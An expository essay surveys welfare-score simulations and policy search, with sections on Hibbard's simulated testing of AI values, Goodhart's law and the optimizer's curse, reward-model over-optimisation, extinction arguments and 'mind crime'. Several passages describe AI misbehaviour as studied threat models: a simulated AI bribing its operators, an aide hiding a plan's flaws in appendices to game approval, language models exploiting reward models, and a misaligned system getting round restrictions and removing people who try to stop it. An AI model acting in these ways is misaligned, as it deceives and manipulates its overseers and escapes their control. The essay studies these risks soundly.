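A simulation might still help people reject a bad welfare score, even if it can't supply a good one. Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* proposes testing an AI system's values in a simulated world before anyone builds the system. The designers write a utility function, which gives a number to each possible history, and look at the future that a system maximising it would expect to create.

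The simulated world comes from a program that only observes. It watches people interact with physical objects and with many safe AI systems of about human ability, and then looks for the single program that best explains what it has seen:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\ P(h\mid q)\,4^{-|q|}$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations, $q$ is a candidate program, and $|q|$ is its length in bits. The formula favours programs that are short and make the observations probable. If one program is ten bits longer than another, it is chosen over the shorter one only if it makes the observations about a million times more probable.

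The proposed AI system then acts in this simulated world until a fixed end date. Because chance plays a part, the designers run the simulation many times. They can explore the results on a map, much as forecasters browse weather simulations, and calculate statistics about people's wealth, health and intelligence. If a utility function that rewards smiling led to a world of people with paralysed faces, the designers would see this and could choose a different function.

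Hibbard's simulation shows what the AI system expects to bring about, which can reveal bad values even if the expectation is wrong. Hibbard doesn't claim that it would predict the future accurately. If the system wrongly expects a harmful policy to make people healthy, the designers will see healthy people on the map.

The formula also selects a program because it reproduces observations, so the program may contain nothing that corresponds to how people feel. Designers would then have to judge welfare from the map and the statistics. They would probably notice if everyone had died, but they might not notice that a healthy, rich population was lonely.

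Hibbard also worries that the AI system could use the simulation to influence the people running it, for example by leaving them a message offering a bribe. He would therefore define its goals entirely within the simulated world, make it indifferent to anything after the end date, and let nobody look until the run was over. He doesn't claim that these measures remove the risk. They also make the last part of each run misleading, because lasting consequences matter less to the system's goals as the end date approaches. He considers the users the greatest risk, because they might be tempted to modify the system to act for them in the real world.

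The method would also need safe, human-level AI systems before it could begin, and Hibbard leaves open how to carry out the calculations in practice. He proves that a computer could find the best program in finite time, but the search could take far too long to be useful.

### Language models as allocators

Besides standing in for the people affected, language models could decide who gets what. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models in this role. Each model was given 63 series of 50 questions and assigned the questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The score multiplied equality by efficiency. Equality was one minus the Gini index of the number of questions each recipient got, and efficiency was correct answers relative to the cost of producing them.

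Of the 20 models, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 30.1, and GPT-5, which ranked near the top of a popular leaderboard for conversation, scored lowest, at 18.0. Assigning tasks at random scored 27.6, a higher score than 15 of the models got. Always choosing the recipient with the fewest tasks so far scored 36.5, higher than any model.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean towards utilitarianism, because the models accepted a lot of inequality for the sake of efficiency. The efficiency scores only partly support this. A simple rule that favoured the most efficient recipients scored 122, while the best model scored 69. A committed utilitarian should have come much closer to 122. The models also saw only the three most recent rounds in full, which would make it harder to follow any consistent policy. Their choices may reflect a lack of skill at allocation more than utilitarianism.

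The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. Threats and temptations made the allocations more equal but less efficient, and limiting the length of the models' answers made the allocations less equal. If a language model helped choose between futures, its choice might change with details of the prompt that have nothing to do with welfare.

"Welfare" in this test means the number of tasks a recipient gets, by analogy with giving people work. The recipients are language models answering questions about general knowledge and mathematics, and the study gives no reason to think they benefit from having more to do. So the ranking shows how well models balance two quantities that the researchers chose, which is little evidence of whether those models would recognise what makes a human life go well.

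### Programs that run exactly with the wrong rules

If the rules of a simulated world are written as ordinary code, people can at least read them. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to turn a plain description of a small world into a program. They accept the program only if it runs and never breaks declared conditions, such as that a queue can't have a negative length. A second language model can also compare the program with the description.

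Running a simulation as code has an advantage over asking a language model to predict each step. Errors in step-by-step predictions build up over a long run, while code applies the same rules every time. On three small worlds with known rules, including a hospital queue and a software team's backlog, the accepted programs matched the correct result in all 24 runs of 20 steps. Step-by-step prediction by a language model produced at least one error in every run.

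But the checks don't establish that the rules are right. Schwoebel and colleagues warn that a world with subtly wrong rules is a "confidently-wrong teacher". When they used a weaker language model to write the programs, every program passed the checks, but none had all the rules exactly right.

A check that deaths are never negative would have exposed the faulty line in the simplified version of World2 that de Jong and Dercksen searched. But no such check could show whether pollution at 20 times its 1970 level really doubles the death rate, because a program with the wrong figure would run just as smoothly. Finding out requires measuring pollution's effect on deaths.

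There may be nothing to measure in this way for a welfare score. A program can check that no money disappears when a tax moves coins from one person to another, but it can't check whether a coin adds as much to one life as to the other. Schwoebel and colleagues make such judgements visible by letting users set the weight of each objective. Their software can also search over the rules of the world, the policy and these weights together. The score might then rise because the weights changed, even though nobody in the simulated world is better off.

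## What strong selection does to a flawed score

A policy can come first in a ranking because it is good or because its score is too high. A search that compares many policies therefore tends to choose one whose score is too high, even if the scoring method is right on average. How much this matters depends on how large the errors can be and which policies they affect.

### Why the winner disappoints

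Write a policy's score as

$$S=V+X$$

where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is the error. Suppose that, across all the policies in a search, $V$ and $X$ each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that they are independent, so the size of the error has nothing to do with how good the policy is.

The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Because $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average. The winning policy's true value is therefore about 2.3.

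Searching a million policies raises the winner's average score to 6.9 and its true value to 3.4. The gap between the two grows, but the extra search still finds a better policy. Its true value is even slightly higher than the 3.2 that a search of 1,000 policies would reach with a perfect score.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such options, it would be 3.24.

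The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are far apart, because the best option then usually scores highest despite the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) later found a mistake in their simulation and corrected their figures for this effect, but the pattern held.

### When large errors decide the winner

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large, but a world model can be wrong by a huge amount. In the simplified World2 that de Jong and Dercksen searched, one faulty line made deaths negative once people became rich enough.

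Suppose the errors instead follow the distribution

$$f(x)=\frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2}$$

These errors still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but a large error is only about 16 times as common as one twice its size. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme result falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table gives the winner's average true value with each kind of error.

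| Policies compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

The kind of error makes almost no difference when there are only ten policies. With a million policies and heavy-tailed errors, the winner scores about 80 on average but is barely better than a policy picked at random.

For example, a policy could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first combination is about 72 billion times more likely. With the heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is only about 15 times rarer than an error of 5, while a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. The second combination is therefore about 18,000 times more likely than the first.

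Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They consider the average true value of all options that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, this average returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. The paper calls this outcome "catastrophic", although the selected options are on average no worse than a random choice. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold instead increases the average true value without limit.

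The theorem applies directly to a rule that accepts any policy scoring above a threshold, so settling for less than the highest score doesn't help if the threshold is very high.

True value may have a heavy tail too, since a few policies might do far more good than the rest. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds that if both tails are equally heavy, an extremely high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from error. A government might reasonably accept those odds if the mistakes were harmless, but the model doesn't show whether they would be.

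Putting an upper limit on the score removes its heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues illustrate a drawback with a program that trades shares. Financial gains and losses are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward gives the program no incentive to pursue or avoid the largest ones. A capped welfare score has the same drawback.

### Correcting each score for its reliability

Smith and Winkler recommend a statistical correction that moves each score towards what is typical, by a larger amount if the score is unreliable. If true values follow a standard normal distribution and a policy's error is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of its true value is

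$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose one policy scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5. The corrected estimates are 4/4 = 1 and 3/1.5 = 2, so the second policy moves ahead. If every score is equally reliable, the correction lowers the winner's estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged.

The correction requires knowing how widely true values vary and how reliable each score is. Analysts can estimate some of this from the scores themselves. For example, if the scores have a variance of 2 and the errors have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of 1. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did the blogger's own paper a year later. This kind of analysis uses the whole group of options to judge how far each score should move.

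Measuring the errors is harder. Scoring the same policies with several models would show how much the results differ, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that the models share. Past results would be better evidence, but nobody has a record of completed hundred-year plans to compare with the predictions made for them.

The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the best estimate of true value is about 1.5 for a score of 3, 1.3 for a score of 4 and 0.4 for a score of 10. Someone who knew this would choose a policy scoring about 3 and reject the one at 80, which gives some support to SatisfIA's upper limits. But someone who assumed that the errors were normally distributed would halve every score, and the policy at 80 would still come first. Extreme errors are rare, so an analyst may not have seen any before the search finds one.

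### When bad policies are harder to score

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent of true value. This assumption is doubtful, because an ambitious plan can both have larger effects than a modest one and be harder to evaluate, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges.

Without independence, selection can do harm even if every score is right on average. Suppose ordinary policies are worth 0 and the model scores them perfectly. Reckless policies are worth −5, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Among 100 reckless policies, the largest error is about 25 on average, so the top one scores about 20 and is selected. It is worth −5, while a random choice from the ordinary policies would have been worth 0.

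Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are normal but only middling policies have them. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Policies worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other policies are scored without error. Only one policy in a billion is really worth 6 or more, but a policy worth 1 scores at least 6 whenever its error is 5 or more, which happens about once in 160 times. As the required score rises, the average true value approaches 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of increasing without limit.

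El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of failure, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

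### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Suppose a government ranks cities' health policies by how many steps the average resident walks each day.

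- **Regressional.** Steps are only partly related to health, so the city with the most steps is probably not the healthiest. The optimiser's curse belongs here.
- **Extremal.** Walking more may be healthy between 3,000 and 12,000 steps, but a policy that makes everyone walk 60,000 would injure people.
- **Causal.** Healthy people may walk more because they are healthy. Making ill people walk more might not help them.
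- **Adversarial.** Once funding depends on the figures, people attach step counters to their dogs.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest to handle, because the statistical correction is designed for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between proxy and goal can change abruptly outside the familiar range. The essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* still treats both as avoidable mistakes. But the negative deaths in World2 didn't show up in an ordinary run, which suggests that such mistakes are easier to spot in hindsight.

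*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional failure may not be what Goodhart's law was originally about. Anyone deciding what to do about a particular search still has to know which kind of failure is likely, because more data can improve a correction for random error but won't stop people from deliberately inflating the score.

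### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that makes chosen outcomes more likely by resetting time until a suitable one occurs. If it resets 99 per cent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of the time when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The device isn't intelligent and has no aims of its own.

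Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't reach her. You set the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building, which satisfies the setting. If you had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck instead.

A flawed score can still produce roughly what you wanted if the selection is weak enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a firefighter carries her 30 metres away, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If the pump makes a future ten times as likely for every 30 metres, the rescue is still about 460 times as likely as the explosion. If it uses the same score but makes a future ten times as likely for every 10 metres, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

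The pump also has a Regret Button, and it strongly avoids futures in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button. The designers meant the button to show whether people were unhappy, but an outcome in which nobody can complain scores as well as one in which nobody wants to. A search that counted complaints in its welfare score could have the same problem.

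Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality, because nobody can foresee which values a particular outcome will involve. This may well be true for a device that can bring about anything physically possible. It doesn't follow for a search that compares a few tax schedules, because the options don't include anything as extreme as blowing up a building. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how much information a full description of human values would contain, and that it never claimed advanced AI would be unable to understand them.

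### Systems that aim for a high rating

Some AI researchers conclude more broadly that nobody should build a system whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. A food minister might have two aides, one who wants him to approve her plans and one who wants people to have enough to eat. Suppose both discover that he never reads appendices. The first aide can get a bad plan approved by putting its drawbacks in an appendix. The second warns the minister, because he might approve a bad plan by accident.

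A more careful minister would catch this trick, but the first aide would still benefit from finding another. If she can propose any plan, the minister has to judge every possible plan correctly, including plans written to confuse or frighten him. Likewise, if a search maximises a welfare score, the score has to be accurate for every simulated world the search could find.

The main difficulty with this advice is getting the second aide. Somebody has to train her, using judgements that are also imperfect. If the trainers praise her whenever a report shows full warehouses, she may come to care about the reports, or about warehouses, more than about hungry people. Supporters reply that her goal need only be roughly right, because she isn't trying to find mistakes in it. Critics answer that if she pursues a slightly wrong goal hard enough, she will also arrive at outcomes where it differs most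 from the right one.

Another suggestion is to consider only a few plans, as people usually do, but whether this helps depends on where the plans came from. A system trained on a million rated plans could offer just three, all of which exploit the same weakness in the ratings. An evaluator only has to be good enough that the particular searcher can't exploit its mistakes, so a score that is safe to use on proposals from civil servants might be unsafe on proposals from a much more capable AI system.

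Like the first aide, the planner in the AI Economist learns whatever raises its score. But it can raise the score only by changing taxes, and the program counts the coins exactly. The remaining sources of error are how the simulated people behave and the choice of what to count.

### Experiments with reward models

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on a proxy that the proxy's errors determine the result. Some of the best-known evidence about it comes from training language models. In one common method, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

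In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judges and called its ratings the gold score. They trained other reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against the imitations. The gold score improved at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

Kovařík and colleagues explain how one kind of failure could arise. Suppose longer answers are usually better because they contain more information. A reward model might then learn to reward length, and a language model trained on its scores would write longer answers that were no more informative. This would explain wasted effort, but explaining a fall in quality requires another factor, such as competition for limited resources. They credit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with showing formally that leaving something important out of a goal can be catastrophic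 when resources are fully used.

Suppose people divide 100 hours a week between paid work and time with family and friends. Their true welfare is the square root of the product of the two amounts, but the score counts only hours of work. Raising work from 30 to 50 hours increases welfare from about 46 to 50, so the score looks like a good guide. Beyond 50 hours, the score keeps rising while welfare falls, to 30 at 90 hours of work and to zero at 100.

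Developers try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\parallel Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q$ describes the original behaviour and $P$ the new one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high average reward while the penalty stays close to zero. Suppose that once in a billion times, the original model gives an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at a million points. If training raises this to once in 10,000 times, the average reward rises by 100 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. A quantiliser drawing from the top 1 per cent could give such an answer at most once in 10 million times.

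Other systems would also earn a high reward, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more probably produce one of those. They also tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and one with 7 billion. Both are small by current standards. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts with the models. Most of the results looked light-tailed, but those for random text on the larger model were ambiguous.

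Random samples rarely include the most extreme texts, so the researchers also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. They found none with enormous rewards. Using the best text they found for 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Writing about 1.7 million answers each time and keeping the best would give the same divergence. The search could easily have missed something, because there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts of the length they tested.

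If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, more optimisation should have kept improving the answers, but Gao and colleagues saw them get worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent, and that the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make answers worse. The reward models in the earlier experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed errors. In either case, the simplest model of selection, which assumes independent normal errors, overestimated the benefit of more optimisation for this task.

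Gao and colleagues didn't expect their experiments to show adversarial failure, because the language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their findings might not hold for more capable systems. Their 2022 curves are therefore a poor basis for deciding how hard it is safe to optimize a much stronger system today.

### Does every goal lead to extinction if pursued far enough?

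The most extreme claim about over-optimisation is that pursuing almost any stated goal without limit would wipe out humanity. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). They take no position on whether it is true, but they set out a representative argument for it and ask what kind of model could test that argument.

The argument starts from the difficulty of defining exactly what people value, including basic concepts such as being alive. A system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it could use almost anything as a resource. People need their bodies and their environment to survive. They might also try to stop the system, which would give it a reason to remove them first. Restrictions would eventually fail, because a powerful enough system could persuade people to act for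 it, build other machines, damage whatever enforced the restrictions or do something nobody had foreseen.

The extinction argument depends on a conflict over resources, as in the example of the 100-hour week. The heavy-tail theorem doesn't establish it, because strong selection in that theorem produces a policy of average value, and the average policy doesn't kill everyone.

A welfare score also differs from many other goals because it counts how people fare. A score that slightly overvalues income relative to health still ranks a world with living people above an empty one. The argument applies only if the error is large enough for a world without humans to score higher. That could happen if the program mistook pictures of smiling people for happy people, or if it counted digital minds that needed the same resources as humans. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect this kind of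 error, beyond the score being imperfect.

The step from disruption to extinction also needs support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't automatically kill them all. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, adapt and survive would all fail. But Sienicki and Sienicki also treat permanent loss of human control as a separate catastrophe, and that could happen while people remained alive and prosperous.

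Kovařík and colleagues list several conditions that a model must meet before it could be informative about the argument:

- People and their happiness can't be ready-made objects in the model, because the argument depends on how hard they are to define.
- The system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The model must include at least one of the ways round restrictions that the argument describes.
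- The designers must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate for this purpose.

None of the simulations in the previous two sections comes close to testing the claim. World2 represents humanity as a single number, so "people" can't be misdefined. The AI Economist's planner can set taxes but can't take the simulated world apart. A search of either model could run forever without causing extinction, and that wouldn't be evidence against the claim.

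A perfect simulation of the real world would meet the conditions, but nobody could find the best strategy in it and prove that it was the best. Kovařík and colleagues therefore suspect that any model rich enough to test the argument will be too complicated to analyse rigorously. Testing the claim by experiment could be dangerous. The direct test is to build an extremely powerful system and see what it does, which nobody should try without already being confident that the claim is false. Even indirect experiments usually require more powerful AI, so they would add to any risk there is.

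Kovařík and colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real. The claim about extinction also concerns only unlimited optimisation, so it doesn't show how much optimisation would be dangerous or whether anyone could build a system capable of that much. They suggest dividing the question into smaller ones that simpler models could answer. One might be how much a score has to leave out before its highest-ranked future contains no people.

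## Could the search itself harm anyone?

In *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, an online post about making AI "friendly", Dolores proposed a procedure much like the one in the opening formula. An AI system would model every person, run the models through each possible future, ask them how satisfied they were, and pick the future with the highest average. One commenter replied that the models "may themselves be people, and they will not be experiencing the best possible lives".

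To find one good future, a search runs many bad ones, some with famines or wars. If the simulated people can suffer, the search may cause the kind of suffering it was meant to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, gives the example of an AI system that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them.

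Saad (2023), in the Sentience Institute report *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, recommends simulating our options before we commit to a long-term future, in case we have missed a serious drawback. But he also warns that an advanced AI system could cause suffering on a catastrophic scale by testing its options this way.

The worry depends on three premises: that the right computation is enough for experience, that accurate prediction requires this kind of computation, and that the interests of the resulting beings count.

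### Can a computation feel anything?

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, whatever hardware it ran on. In a well-known argument for this view, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. You would keep talking and acting exactly as before. It is hard to believe that your experience could fade along the way without your ever being able to mention it.

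John Searle objected that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain may not produce a mind. Those who think a simulation could be conscious reply that a simulated calculator does add, and experience could be more like adding than wetness. Some theories tie consciousness to a machine's physical organisation, so two computers running the same program could differ in consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman reject the best known of these theories, integrated information theory, because it can assign a system any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological abilities.

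Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median expert gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle. Some of the experts study digital minds, so they may be more inclined than others to believe in them. Saad estimated that, if technological progress continues over the next century, there is about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible. If they do, he gave a 40 per cent chance that people run them on a large scale without believing the minds are conscious. Together these estimates imply about a 24 per cent chance that this happens, given continued progress.

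The probability for today's programs is much lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concludes that current AI systems could be moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake) only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some non-obvious way. World3 doesn't contain individuals at all. The agents in the AI Economist are a slightly harder case, because they learn from rewards. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a learning program controlling a virtual animal could learn to protect an injured limb and seek virtual painkillers. Scientists treat such behaviour as a sign of pain in real animals, but the program might behave this way without feeling pain.

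### Does accurate prediction require a mind?

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* compares predicting people with predicting planets. Astronomers' predictions became very accurate only when they could track a simplified model of each planet from moment to moment. An AI system that tries to predict people as accurately as possible may similarly end up with a working model of a person's mind, which would claim to be conscious for much the same reasons as the person does. According to *Mindcrime*, Arbital's introduction to the subject, the model could be a person without being the same person as the one it models.

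Many predictions don't need this much detail. A program can predict a commuter's route by finding the quickest way to her office, without modelling her feelings. It can also estimate what a group will do without modelling any individual member. Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows that such shortcuts prevent consciousness, since the parts of a model that programmers call abstract are still part of the computation. That is a fair question about a very detailed model, but it gives little reason to worry about an equation for average income.

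Peng and colleagues' digital twins seemed to get most of their accuracy from what is typical of people in general. A developer who wanted to correct the twins' errors about individuals might add the kind of detail that makes a simulated person more likely to have experiences.

A search that ranks futures by welfare has a further reason to add detail, because welfare depends partly on what people feel. But a doctor can tell from outward signs that a burn hurts, without burning anyone to find out. If programs can estimate welfare in the same way, the second premise is false for most searches. That premise is probably the weakest of the three for a search among tax schedules, but it is more plausible for Hibbard's method, which runs a program fitted to detailed observations of people.

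### Would simulated people count?

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) sets out the argument that we owe it to beings that can suffer to reduce their suffering where we can, because suffering is against the interests of whoever experiences it. This would apply to simulated people if they can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman write that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips.

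Some contract theories of morality give weight only to beings that can help or harm us, which a person inside a discarded run can't do. But those theories also fit poorly with common views about animals. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines kicking a dog with the permission of an owner who dislikes dogs. Most people would say the kick wrongs the dog, even though it doesn't wrong the owner.

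Moral status may not require experience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have a stronger claim to moral status based on the higher capacities that give humans a special dignity. Simulated people with those capacities might then count morally even if the first premise is false.

Researchers who use simulations often assume that they harm no one. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (2025) recommends language models as a way to study conflict and stress without the ethical problems of the Stanford Prison Experiment, which distressed its human volunteers. This is reasonable as long as the simulated people feel nothing. If later ones do, such experiments will distress them instead of human volunteers. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue more generally that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to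 keep humans safe from them while also treating them well.

### What a million discarded runs might cost

In a hypothetical case, a country of 50 million people compares a million policies by running each one once. Every run follows a thousand simulated people for 50 years. The unit of welfare is a "good year", one year of an ordinary happy life. The winning policy gives each real citizen 0.01 more good years per year than a policy picked at random, for a total of 25 million good years over 50 years. Life in the discarded runs averages −0.2 good years per person per year, which is slightly worse than nothing.

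If $p$ is the probability that the simulated people count as much as real ones, the expected result is

$$\text{net gain}=G-p\,N\,m\,T\,h$$

where $G$ is the gain from the better policy, $N$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the number of people in each, $T$ is the number of years, and $h$ is the harm per person per year. With these numbers, $N\,m\,T\,h$ is 10 billion good years, so the search does more harm than good if $p$ is above 1 in 400.

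A smaller search does much better. In the simple model of selection with normally distributed errors, the best-scoring of 1,000 policies is about two-thirds as good as the best-scoring of a million, but the search causes only a thousandth of the harm. The table gives the net gain in millions of good years.

| Probability that simulated people count | 1,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.7 | **24** |
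| 1 in 1,000 | **16.7** | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | **16.6** | −75 |
| 1 in 10 | **15.7** | −975 |
| Certain | **6.7** | −9,975 |

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulated people count, the large search is still a net benefit, but its last 999,000 runs aren't worth making, because they add about 8 million good years and do harm equal to about 10 million. The small search is worthwhile even if the simulated people certainly count.

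The answer depends mainly on $p$, because the programmers know how many runs they made, but reasonable people could disagree about $p$ by a factor of a thousand. It also depends on whether the simulated lives are bad. If they averaged +0.2 instead of −0.2, the discarded runs would add to total welfare, and a planner who wanted the highest total would have a reason to keep running simulations after finding the best policy. Someone who doubts that extra people make a world better would reject that conclusion.

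These expected values also don't show how risky the search is. All the runs use the same kind of program, so probably either nearly all the simulated people count or none do. If the chance that they count is 1 in 1,000, the large search will almost certainly harm nobody, but there is a small chance that it does 400 times as much harm as good.

Bostrom warns against ignoring such chances. In his example, two exterminators are about to release gas into a sealed building when one of them hears what might be knocking. The other says that unless he is certain, they should stop wasting time and start. Releasing the gas then would be reckless. The example supports checking the building, but it doesn't show how faint a sound should stop the work.

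Others think the benefits could justify the harm. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* would still call an AI system a qualified success if it simulated suffering people only until it matured enough to see that this was wrong, because the later benefits would be far larger than the harm. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too.

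Faster computers wouldn't reduce the harm if Bostrom and Shulman are right that running a computation in half the time produces the same experience. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, notes that a digital mind could conceivably fit many lifetimes into a few hours. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience. Someone who thinks exact repeats add nothing would count less harm, but only for the parts of the runs that are identical.

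The formula for choosing a policy leaves out any harm to the simulated people. It uses their welfare only to predict the welfare of real people. By the time the search picks a policy, the runs are over, and any harm they did is the same whichever policy wins. Subtracting that harm from every score would therefore leave the ranking unchanged. Somebody has to consider it earlier, when deciding how many runs to make and how detailed they should be.

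### Ways to reduce the harm

Bostrom suggests adapting the rules for animal experiments, under which researchers should avoid using animals where they can, use fewer of them, and make the experiments less painful.

To avoid simulating people altogether, a search would have to use aggregate equations, as World3 does. But averages don't show how welfare is distributed, so a prioritarian score could not be calculated from them.

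A compromise is to compare all million policies with a coarse model and run only the best 20 in detail. In the invented example, the simulated people would then lose at most 200,000 good years, less than 1 per cent of the original gain. But the coarse model might eliminate the best policy before the detailed one could test it, as the simplified World2 could have done.

Yudkowsky would prefer a test that identifies programs that are definitely not people. The test could wrongly flag any number of harmless programs, provided it never cleared a person. He admits he has only trivial versions of such a test. Arbital adds that if a test blocks the best way of modelling humans, a capable AI system will look for the next best, which may create a person in a way nobody foresaw. We also can't simply ask an AI system to design the test, because it would have to understand consciousness without simulating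 anything conscious.

The programmers could also stop a run once people in it start to do badly. If the harm is spread evenly over 50 years, stopping after 10 avoids four-fifths of it. But Snower's best path begins with a sharp cut in food, so this rule could eliminate it in the first year. The programmers also wouldn't learn how bad a disaster becomes or whether people recover. And they would need a way to tell when the simulated people were suffering. *Digital Suffering* (Saad, 2023) describes a strategy that Saad and Adam Bradley call Access Monitor Prevent, which aims to find out what future digital minds experience and to prevent them from suffering.

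Stopping a run may itself harm the simulated people. Arbital calls erasing a conscious program murder. Letting the run continue only postpones the problem, since every run ends eventually. If ending a run counts as killing, Barrington's rule would forbid the million-run search even at a 1 in 1,000 probability that the simulated people matter morally, as long as a safe option existed. But someone whose life is worse than nothing may be better off if it ends, at least if the end is painless.

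Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the final state of advanced AI systems so that people could revive them later, and think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this. For many simulations, saving the program, its inputs and its random numbers would be enough to reconstruct them exactly. Storage helps the simulated people only if somebody later resumes their lives in better conditions, which could take far more resources than the original search.

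Simulated people could instead be made unable to feel bad. Saad suggests replacing animals in experiments with simulated ones that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. This might work for testing a drug's effect on the liver, but if a search asked simulated people of this kind how they felt during a famine, they would have nothing bad to report. Bostrom and Shulman consider happy digital actors who play characters in pain. An actor could behave like a hungry person without being hungry, but the search's results would then depend on how well the actor understood hunger. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an actor who prepared by "method acting" might create a model of the character that suffered.

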